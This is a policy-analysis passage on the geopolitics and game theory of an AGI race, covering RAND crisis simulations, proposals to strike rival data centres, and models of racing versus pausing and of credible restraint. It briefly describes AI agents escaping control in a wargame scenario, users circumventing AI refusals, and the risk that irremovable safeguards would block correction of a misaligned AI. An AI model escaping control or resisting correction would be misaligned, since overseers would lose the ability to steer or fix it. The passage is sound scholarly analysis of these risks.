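RAND has also tested how people might react to a rival's progress. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president during an AI crisis. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), a report on one of these exercises, describes the usual format. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their professional backgrounds and knowledge, meet for two hours without preparation and respond to a crisis that develops over two turns. Researchers take notes and then look for themes that recur in several runs.

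The Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, is the most relevant to a catching-up developer. Its crisis starts with the follower's decision to accelerate. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

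Predd and colleagues report that participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some wanted to give American laboratories access to private or even classified data. Participants also had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Their advice varied with their beliefs about AGI:

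| What a participant believed | What the participant tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| The first state to build AGI gains an advantage from being first | A more aggressive response, quick enough to require bypassing normal government procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater danger than AI's threat to humanity | Action to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American progress |
| AI's safety risks are the greater concern | An understanding with China, even at the cost of some American advantage |

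How seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous also varied with their view of the first-mover advantage. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding about belief, but it is weak evidence that the belief caused the difference, because RAND did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already favoured a hard line against China may have been more willing to believe that AGI would be decisive. RAND's list of main findings does not mention military strikes.

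In Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and participants learn only in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. Before then, some suspected China and others suspected terrorists or a rogue AI, and they favoured incompatible responses despite having the same evidence. A government that guessed wrong could punish a follower for an accident it had nothing to do with.

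The exercises can't show how likely any of this is. Participants played Americans, no Chinese government responded to their moves, and they knew that nobody would die. The designers also chose the crisis. Smith and colleagues use the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis. For a follower, the most useful result may be that the leader's officials would struggle to judge whether the follower's programme was about to succeed. If the follower exaggerated its progress to impress people at home, the leader could conclude that it had little time left to act.

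### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House. The report considers strikes directly. It examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, without predicting whether or when AGI will arrive.

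Stokes wants the American government to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run China's systems. They also include preventive strikes before China has AGI. The United States leads by some months, but Stokes thinks China could still make a surprise breakthrough and points to its progress in robotics. At an event after the report came out, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. They would also have to choose targets and weapons and consider the risk of a general war.

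The proposal is to prepare for strikes, not to carry them out now. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, still called it the "height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in the future, and warned of war between two nuclear powers.

Stokes describes a leader about to be overtaken, a case that Burdette and Demelash's framework makes easier to assess. The expected shift in power would be large if AGI were decisive, but it is much less certain whether an attack would work. If the breakthrough were a surprise, the US government might learn of it late and know little about where to aim. If China had already finished its model, it could copy the model to other sites before the attack. Strikes on data centres would then reduce how widely China could use its AGI but would not eliminate it.

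American officials had the same doubt about targets in 1964, when they decided not to attack China, which did not yet have nuclear weapons. The consequences of an attack would be far worse now, so strikes on data centres would need a much larger benefit to be justified.

Stokes also suggests that the United States might copy or steal China's AGI. He thinks China's own alleged thefts of American intellectual property would justify this, although for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets. Theft could help a country that has just lost its lead to catch up, with much less risk of war than bombing.

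Even if preventive strikes are only a contingency plan, discussing them in public gives a follower such as China more reason to hide its progress and protect its data centres. These measures would make American intelligence less reliable and an attack harder to carry out. They might also persuade some American officials that time was running out.

### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to press reports. The strikes are evidence that governments may attack commercial computing facilities in wartime. They also show that a company can expose its equipment to attack by placing it near a war between other countries.

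Iran's strikes on data centres are poor evidence that a follower would attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Iran was not a serious competitor in the race, and it was already fighting the United States, so bombing the data centres did not require starting a war. The sites were also in two small countries without nuclear weapons. An attack on a major AI project inside the United States or China would carry a very different risk.

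Mueller wrote that in a war over Taiwan, either side might strike the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or weaken its economy and armed forces. A catching-up developer could therefore lose its data centres in a war that began for reasons unrelated to AI, even if the leader in AI had never considered a preventive attack.

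## Models in which an accident ruins both sides

A strike on a data centre hurts its owner and may help a rival, but an AI that escaped human control could ruin both. This shared risk is the main reason an AI race is not zero-sum. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and losing −1, but an accident harms each side by 5. Without an accident, the two payoffs add up to 0. With a 30% chance of an accident, they add up to −3 on average, and with a 10% chance, to −1. The two sides can therefore create a gain to share by making an accident less likely.

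Recent models differ on whether the prospect of a bad enough accident should make a follower slow down. In one, making the catastrophe worse does not discourage either side from deploying. In another, the leader holds back while the follower takes the gamble. A third line of argument implies that a follower with little hope of winning should stop first. The results differ mostly because of different assumptions about what happens to the risk when one side holds back.

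### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a preemption game between two states that could each deploy AGI. Tan calls whichever state deploys first the "Leader", even if the other had the better AI until then.

Deploying AGI costs an amount *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*, and the second state receives a share *S* of that value. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, with a harm of *D* to each state. The expected payoffs are:

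- for the state that deploys first, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other state, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state wants to deploy first if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs include the expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so this term cancels. The state deploys if *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), which doesn't depend on *D*.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 4 and costs 1 to deploy, that only the first state to deploy gains this value, and that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that does 20 in harm to each state. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8, while letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 20 = −4. Like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys instead. If the harm doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8,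 and deploying first is still better by 2.2.

A state without a rival would deploy this AGI only if it was worth more than 6.25, the value at which the expected benefits equal the expected harm. A state with a rival would deploy it at any value above 1.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". When the harm is 40, the region extends up to 11.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which the states act against their own interests.

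The probability of an accident still affects whether a state deploys, because a state wins the prize only if its AGI works. In the example, a state would hold back if it thought the risk was above 75%. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not end the race. If such a disaster raised both states' estimates of the risk from 20% to 50%, the advantage of deploying first would shrink from 2.2 to 1, but both would still want to deploy.

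Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The harm of a nuclear war is therefore only a reason not to attack, and the more destructive the war would be, the stronger that reason is. A short article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same contrast, on the grounds that everyone shares the risk of extinction from AGI but only the winner gets the prize.

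### Whether waiting changes the risk

Tan's result requires the risk to be the same whether a state deploys or waits. Tan says that waiting has no effect on the likelihood of a catastrophe, and this holds in the comparison above, where the rival of a state that waits deploys immediately with the same chance of an accident. But another equation in the paper, π = 1 − *e*^(−λτ), makes AGI safer the longer the states study it, where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. Under this equation, waiting reduces the risk if it delays deployment.

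Suppose that a year of research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and that a catastrophe does a harm of 20. If both states wait, each has an even chance of deploying first next year, and waiting is worth −0.7 to each on average, compared with −1.8 for deploying now. If only one state waits, it gets −4 on average. A state should therefore wait only if it thinks there is more than a 67% chance that its rival will wait too. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because a worse one makes restraint easier. With a harm of 40 the threshold falls to 42%, and with no harm a state should never wait.

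Tan's conclusion therefore holds for a state that is nearly certain its rival is about to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. That may be realistic for the last weeks of a close race but is less convincing for the years before.

A catching-up developer helps create the conditions for this kind of race. Tan accepts that a state could safely take its time if monitoring proved that its rival was years from being able to deploy, but that reassurance disappears as the gap closes. Monitoring could even make the end of the race more dangerous, because a follower that saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

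*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that more time would make AI safer. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, which has little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a test goes badly. Laws and institutions also need time to adapt. Supporters of racing answer that researchers learn the most from the most capable systems, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This is a reasonable point about engineering, but faster engineering doesn't prevent misuse or war.

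Waiting also changes the risk if one state is more careful than the other. In that case the catastrophe term no longer cancels. If the second state gets nothing, the advantage of deploying first becomes:

π(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". A state that believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's has more reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the severity of the potential catastrophe. Tan thinks this helps explain why AI executives who warn about extinction, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, still compete to build AGI.

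Under the same formula, a follower can be better off waiting. Suppose the follower caught up by cutting corners, so that its AGI has a 70% chance of being safe and the leader's has an 80% chance. Deploying first is then worth 0.2 less to the follower than letting the leader go ahead if the harm is 20, and 2.2 less if the harm is 40. But to decide to wait on these grounds, the follower would have to admit that it is more careless than the leader, and few developers are likely to believe that about themselves.

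### Racing or pausing: four possible outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds more room for restraint than Tan does. In its model, a leader and a follower each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Their decisions depend on four quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far ahead the leader is
- the winner's advantage, *W*, between 0 and 1, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*
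- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which can be greater than the value of winning
- uncertainty, σ, which makes a small lead count for less

A state that races gains 0.15 on the same scale as the gap, and if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The model uses the same number for both, so a state that takes more risk automatically becomes faster by the same amount. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of experts. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about that bad. The 15% is therefore a judgement about a wide range of opinion.

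A state that pauses takes no risk but can still win. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. The model therefore resembles a choice between careful and reckless development more than one between building superintelligence and giving it up.

The model has four possible outcomes, depending on its parameter values. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. "Trust" is a trust dilemma, so the states may either both race or both pause. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races.

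### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Subversion is the most interesting outcome for a follower, because the follower can gamble without making the leader gamble too. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is *P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). A state's gain from racing while its rival pauses is measured by *B* = 0.15/σ. Subversion requires two conditions from the paper's appendix to hold.

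First, the follower must prefer to race when the leader pauses:

*C* < (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*P* − 1

The limit on *C* is higher when the leader is further ahead, because a distant follower is unlikely to win by being careful and so gives up little by taking risks.

Second, the leader must prefer to pause even though the follower is racing:

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

This limit falls as the leader's chance of winning rises, because a leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful.

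Some value of *C* satisfies both conditions only if *P*/(1 − *P*) is greater than 0.85*e*^*B*, or equivalently, if the gap is larger than 0.15 + σ ln 0.85. If σ is 0.1, the gap must exceed about 0.134. Since racing gains the follower 0.15, the leader must be far enough ahead that racing would bring the follower roughly level at best.

With a gap of 0.2, σ at 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, so that the loser gets nothing, the follower has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%. With *C* at 2, racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.21, to the follower, and pausing is worth 0.12, so it races. The leader gets about 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, because racing would improve its chance of winning but also add to the danger, so it pauses. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if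 both race.

The appendix formulas give these results for other gaps and costs:

| Gap | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | below 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |

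In this model, as in "Racing to the Precipice", catching up part of the way can be worse for the follower than staying behind. Suppose *C* is 2. When the follower narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.2, the leader continues to pause, and the follower's expected payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.21. When the gap narrows to 0.1, the leader starts racing, the follower's payoff falls to −0.07, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. A follower that then draws level gets 0.5 if the two states manage to pause together and about 0.13 if they don't.

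The paper says that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the two states are level. That is true in the sense that a race between level states can last at costs as high as 8.9. But at costs between 1.6 and 2.8, level states can avoid a race, while states with a gap of 0.1 between them cannot. A level state has an even chance of winning safely, so it has more to lose by gambling than a state slightly behind.

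A better outcome for the loser makes the follower more cautious. With a gap of 0.2, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.5 lowers the value of *C* at which the follower pauses from 3.6 to about 1.3. More uncertainty (a higher σ) also makes the follower more cautious, because racing then improves its chances by less. In the formulas, one state always succeeds, so σ measures only how much luck affects which state that is, although the paper describes it as partly doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

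The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a reckless follower that loses does no harm. The paper acknowledges that a real loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, in which case the leader's caution would not protect anyone for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that misuse, war or a gradual loss of control could come years after the first AGI, even if that AGI did what its makers wanted.

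The paper argues that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. It cites a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Signing a declaration is much easier than giving up a chance to win. At a gap of 0.2, a follower pauses only if it thinks losing control would be more than three and a half times as bad as winning would be good.

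### Pausing from behind

A follower that is almost certain to lose the race can still reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose the leader is hurrying only because the follower is close. If the follower stops and proves that it has stopped, the leader can spend more time on safety, which makes the follower more likely to survive even though it still loses the race.

To test this argument, suppose a follower values its own win at 1, the leader's win at 0.4 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If both race, the chance of an accident is 30%. If the follower pauses and the leader then slows down, the chance is 10%. With *p* as the follower's chance of winning a race that ends without an accident, its expected payoffs are:

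- for racing, 0.7 × (*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)) − 0.3*C*
- for pausing, 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1*C*

Racing is better only if *p* is greater than (0.08 + 0.2*C*)/0.42. The follower needs about a 19% chance of winning if *C* is 0, and about 67% if *C* is 1. If *C* is above 1.7, it should pause even if it is sure to win.

These results depend on the leader's response. If the leader doesn't slow down, the chance of an accident stays at 30%, and pausing is worth only 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3*C*. The term −0.3*C* appears in both payoffs and cancels, as in Tan's model. Racing is better by 0.42*p*, so it is the better choice at any positive chance of winning, however terrible the accident would be.

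A pause can be worthwhile even if the follower isn't sure that the leader will slow down in response. If *C* is 1 and the follower has a 10% chance of winning, it should pause if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance that the leader will slow down. With a 40% chance of winning, it would need to be 60% confident. A pause might also reduce the risk directly, since one fewer developer would be building dangerous systems. If that alone cut the risk from 30% to 25%, a follower with less than about a 17% chance of winning should pause even if the leader didn't slow down.

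A leader that valued the outcomes in the same way would often want to respond by slowing down. If *C* is 1 and the follower has stopped for good, slowing down is worth 0.8 to the leader and hurrying is worth 0.4. Even if the follower might restart and overtake the leader, slowing down would still be better unless the chance of that was above about 74%, or about 37% if *C* is 0.

But a real leader might not be able to tell whether the pause was genuine, or might think the risk of an accident was too small to matter. It could also have a third competitor close behind, in which case the follower's pause would give it no extra time. Followers far behind give up the least by pausing, but their pause is also the least likely to affect the leader, because it wasn't worried about them. A close follower's pause would be more useful, but that follower would be giving up a much better chance of winning.

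The argument also depends on how much a pause can achieve. If AI improves in sudden jumps, the leader may finish before it has time to slow down. If a few extra months of safety work reduced the risk only from 30% to 28%, a follower with *C* at 1 should race if its chance of winning was above about 7%, rather than above 67%. A follower that thinks the leader's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe gains nothing by making that victory safer.

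### When both sides would hold back together

Tan starts with a race that has already begun. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), starts earlier and finds that shared risk can make cooperation possible. Two equal countries each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm of *c*.

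Suppose *A* is 1, *B* is 0.4 and *x* is 20%. The payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps a normal pace | 0.70 | 0.52 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 0.88 − *c* | 0.70 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating too, whatever the harm, because *c* cancels. But if the rival keeps a normal pace, the country does better by doing the same as long as *c* is greater than 0.18. More generally, *c* must be greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below that level, and a coordination problem similar to the trust dilemma if it is above.

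The worse the catastrophe would be, the less a country has to trust its rival before restraint makes sense. In this example, a country should keep a normal pace if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than 0.18/*c*. That chance has to be above 60% if *c* is 0.3, but only above 20% if *c* is 0.9. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for countries to verify each other's pace of development.

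The harm in their model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They note that different strategies could make sense if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. For example, if the harm is 0.3 when one accelerates and 0.5 when both do, a country with an accelerating rival gets 0.22 by keeping a normal pace and 0.20 by accelerating, so it should hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that invest in round after round until one builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI seems far away and steady development is profitable in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 0.1, which is low enough to tempt each country to accelerate if there were only a single round. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the temptation disappears when countries earn only about 0.009 more per round at a normal pace than by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, they have to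 earn 0.08 more. This result is less encouraging if developers make more money by releasing new models quickly, since steady development would then earn less in every round.

Root's study, also for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated competition. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest economically if they cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does. Root finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do AGI-based "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The only factor in Root's models that could lead to cooperation is the buildup of shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control. Tan, by contrast, argues that shared danger can't restrain a race. They may disagree because Root's dangers build up over time, so restraint can presumably reduce them.

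### How much winning is worth

All these results also depend on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. It might dominate a country whose AI was fifteen generations behind, but not one that was a single generation behind. Followers can also stay close by copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security was generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop the most capable state hackers.

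Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of these points conclusive. But if the points are right, a catching-up developer has less to fear from finishing second, so it needs a better reason to take risks.

They illustrate their case with payoff tables. In the first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing is better whatever the other does. To reflect the dangers of a race, they then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, but racing is still better in either case. Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

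But after that change, if the other country holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government that took the numbers literally would still race. Holding back could be the better choice only if the payoff for racing alone fell at least slightly below 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. If racing would certainly provoke the rival to race, its payoff is 1, and holding back has a higher payoff unless there is at least a 67% chance that the rival will race anyway. The one-shot version of Abraham and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because its countries choose without seeing each other's decision. In a repeated version, the countries can agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from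 then on. This threat can keep both at the normal pace if AGI seems far away and they do better in the meantime by holding back than by accelerating together.

### Which assumptions lead to which answer

Tan is right that shared ruin does not restrain a developer whose choice has no effect on the risk. The other models reach different answers because one side's restraint makes an accident less likely:

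| If the follower holds back | Does a worse catastrophe restrain it? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The leader carries on and is just as likely to cause an accident | No | Race if the chance of winning is worth the expense |
| The leader carries on and is less careful than the follower | No, it adds to the pressure to race | Race harder |
| The leader is already being careful | Yes, if it is bad enough | Gamble at a moderate cost and pause at a high one |
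| The leader slows down in response | Yes | Pause unless it has a good chance of winning |
| The leader may hold back too, but has to choose at the same time | Yes, because less trust is enough | Hold back if the leader is likely to do so |

The row that applies to a follower can change as it catches up. While the follower is far behind, the leader may be careful enough for the third row to apply. As the follower gets close, the leader has more reason to hurry, but it would also gain more if the follower paused, so the fourth row becomes more plausible. If both are ready to deploy and neither can see what the other is doing, they may end up in the first row, where fear of an accident no longer deters either.

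## Whether a leader can promise not to use its advantage

A follower may fear the leader's victory even if the leader's AI works perfectly, because the leader could use it to dominate everyone else. The follower would have less reason to attack if it believed the leader would leave it alone. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists reassurance, along with denial and punishment, as a way to avert an attack, but a leader's promise can reassure the follower only if the follower believes it.

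In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten a rival's survival, even with AI that would make it easy, and call the opposite "trampling". A leader that promised restraint would still keep its lead, because it would not have to slow down or share its technology.

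The promise would have to come mainly from the government, although American companies build the AI. Companies have made their own pledges, but a foreign government may see little difference between a company and the state behind it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as a sign of American state power.

### What the follower has to believe

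The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* contains a simple model. The leader makes a promise or sends some other signal, and the follower then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the follower doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample the follower. War lowers each side's payoff by *c*, and being trampled lowers the follower's payoff by a larger amount, *V_B*. The follower therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is greater than *c*/*V_B*.

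Suppose that the follower loses 2 from a war and 10 from being trampled, so it prefers war when the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, that chance depends only on the leader's intentions. If the follower thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader would trample it, a promise would have to lower that estimate to 20% to prevent a war.

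A real follower would also doubt whether the leader could gain a decisive advantage. It might see only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the leader would get one if it were. With an 80% chance that a leader with the advantage would trample the follower, the overall chance of trampling would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. A promise that cut the 80% to 60% would lower the total to 18%, which is low enough to keep the peace. This is why Patell and Guest expect restraint to be much easier to prove to an uncertain rival than to one that is sure of American dominance and hostility.

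The model also assumes that a preventive war would be certain to stop the leader. If the chance were only 50%, the threshold would rise from 20% to 40%, and the uncertain follower would not attack even without a promise.

### Two reasons to doubt the promise

A leader's promise not to use its advantage is an extreme case of the commitment problem, because the leader would have to keep the promise after becoming far stronger than everyone else. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties.

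The power-shift problem is that a penalty that would restrain a state today may not restrain it once it is much stronger. A $1 trillion fine would cost the United States about 3% of its current annual output. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the same fine would cost only 0.3%, while the gains from dominance might be far greater. Past good behaviour is also weak evidence that the United States would keep its promise, since other countries could still resist it then.

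The type-shift problem is that intentions change. In game theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, here how much its leaders want to dominate their rivals. Most models of signalling keep a state's type fixed, but a new president may want different things, and power may change those already in office. If *p* is the chance that a sincere leader will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage, the follower keeps the peace only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V_B*. With the numbers above, even a follower that fully trusted the current government would attack if it thought the chance of such a change was above 20%.

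### Four kinds of costly signal

A promise alone proves little, so international relations scholars look for costly signals. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects the size of that cost.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
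|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit with a neutral third party | Yes, if the deposit is worth at least as much as the gain |

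In the model, tying hands (making a promise that carries a penalty if broken) works only if *V_D* ≤ *m*, where *V_D* is what an aggressive leader would gain by using its advantage against the follower and *m* is the penalty. A penalty of 6 is enough if the gain is 5, but almost useless if AI raises the gain to 50.

Sincere and aggressive leaders would both promise not to use their advantage, because both want to avoid a preventive war. The follower therefore can't tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces. The promise can work only by making it unprofitable for the leader to break it.

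A large enough penalty has no obvious source. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could normally refuse to cooperate with a state that had lied to them, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which suggests that the prospect of lost reputation can make assurances believable. They expect reputation to have some effect even on a dominant state, since its leaders might prefer being admired to ruling as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

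Sunk costs fail for a different reason. Mobilising troops can show that a state is ready to fight, because a state that cares little about a dispute won't want to pay for it. But suppose a leader could avoid a war that would cost it 2 by paying to show good intentions. A sincere leader would pay up to 2, but an aggressive one would pay up to 7, because it would also gain 5 from trampling the follower later. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the sincere one too. Installment costs have the same defect, because the leader owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

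Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives if war comes. Building shelters therefore makes a state's threat to fight more believable. To signal restraint, the leader would instead need to put down a deposit that it got back by keeping the peace. The condition is again *V_D* ≤ *m*, with *m* now the size of the deposit. A deposit has an advantage over a pledge because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to punish a betrayal.

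### When the follower expects to catch up

A follower that is closing the gap may need the leader's promise to hold for only a few years. Suppose a sincere government has a 5% chance each year of turning aggressive. The chance that it does so within three years is about 14%, which is below the 20% threshold, but within twenty years it is about 64%. A follower that expected to catch up in three years could therefore accept a promise that would be too risky for one that expected to need twenty.

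This assumes that the leader wouldn't use its advantage to stop the follower from catching up. Strictly, an advantage that the follower can wait out isn't decisive, but it might become decisive if the leader used it before the follower caught up.

One version of the model includes this temptation by making an aggressive leader lose *r* if it does nothing with its advantage, which may disappear if the follower develops its own powerful AI. The penalty for breaking the promise then has to exceed *V_D* + *r*, so if *r* is 1, a penalty of 5.5 would no longer be enough. When the follower is improving rapidly, the promise doesn't need to last as long, but an aggressive leader has more reason to break it. The model doesn't show which effect is stronger.

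If the leader is afraid enough of losing its advantage, the follower can learn whether it is aggressive by seeing whether it makes the promise. Suppose *r* is 3 and the penalty is 8. An aggressive leader would lose 2 in a war now, but 3 if it made the promise, whether it kept or broke it. It would therefore refuse to make the promise, and the follower would know it was aggressive and attack.

### Taking the option away

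A leader could avoid the need for a penalty by making trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader might guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing weapons that would overwhelm a rival, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if the government ordered them to. A follower that was sure of the guarantee would not need to judge the leader's intentions.

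Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably refuses certain requests, since users keep finding ways around the refusals. A follower would also have to check that the leader's known systems were harmless and that it had no others. One inspection would not be enough, because someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals. Ruling out a secret system might require tracking most of the computing power in the United States.

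Even a harmless AI could make discoveries that people turn into weapons. A guarantee that covered such discoveries would also rule out much useful science.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI that has the wrong goals, and a guarantee that nobody could remove would make that harder. Such a guarantee might calm a frightened follower but also increase the chance of an accident that ruined both sides.

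### What the United States could do now

No measure available in the near future is likely to convince a rival by itself. Patell and Guest suggest combining several, hoping that together they would lower the rival's estimate of the danger enough.

**Diplomacy** is the easiest to start. A government can give private assurances it doesn't mean, but years of regular contact can show whether its aims are changing and whether its rivals believe it. Diplomats can also emphasise benefits that both countries would share, such as cures for diseases. A modest precedent is the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) treats it as a possible basis for talks about mutual restraint in AI. The agreement requires much less of either side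 than a promise to give up dominance would.

**Model specifications** are documents in which developers set out how they want an AI to behave. Developers could include a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty, in line with commitments the United States has already made in the United Nations Charter. An American government could probably get around this requirement, but doing so unnoticed would be harder if the rules required a public process for changing the specification and an audit whenever someone removed the safeguard.

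**Hardware limits** would go further by building restrictions into the chips that run AI. Researchers have proposed devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, but they may take several years to develop. They also would not prevent dangerous inventions that came from harmless-looking research.

**Institutional design** means changing who can decide to use AI against another country and how they decide. A president could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty. The Defense Department could stop withholding details of its most secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the congressional committees that oversee them. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a nuclear or non-nuclear attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

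Congress would have to word such a law carefully. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might end much sooner and involve no soldiers. Covert action is another gap, because exceptions in the current law let a president tell only eight senior members of Congress about an operation, or delay telling them.

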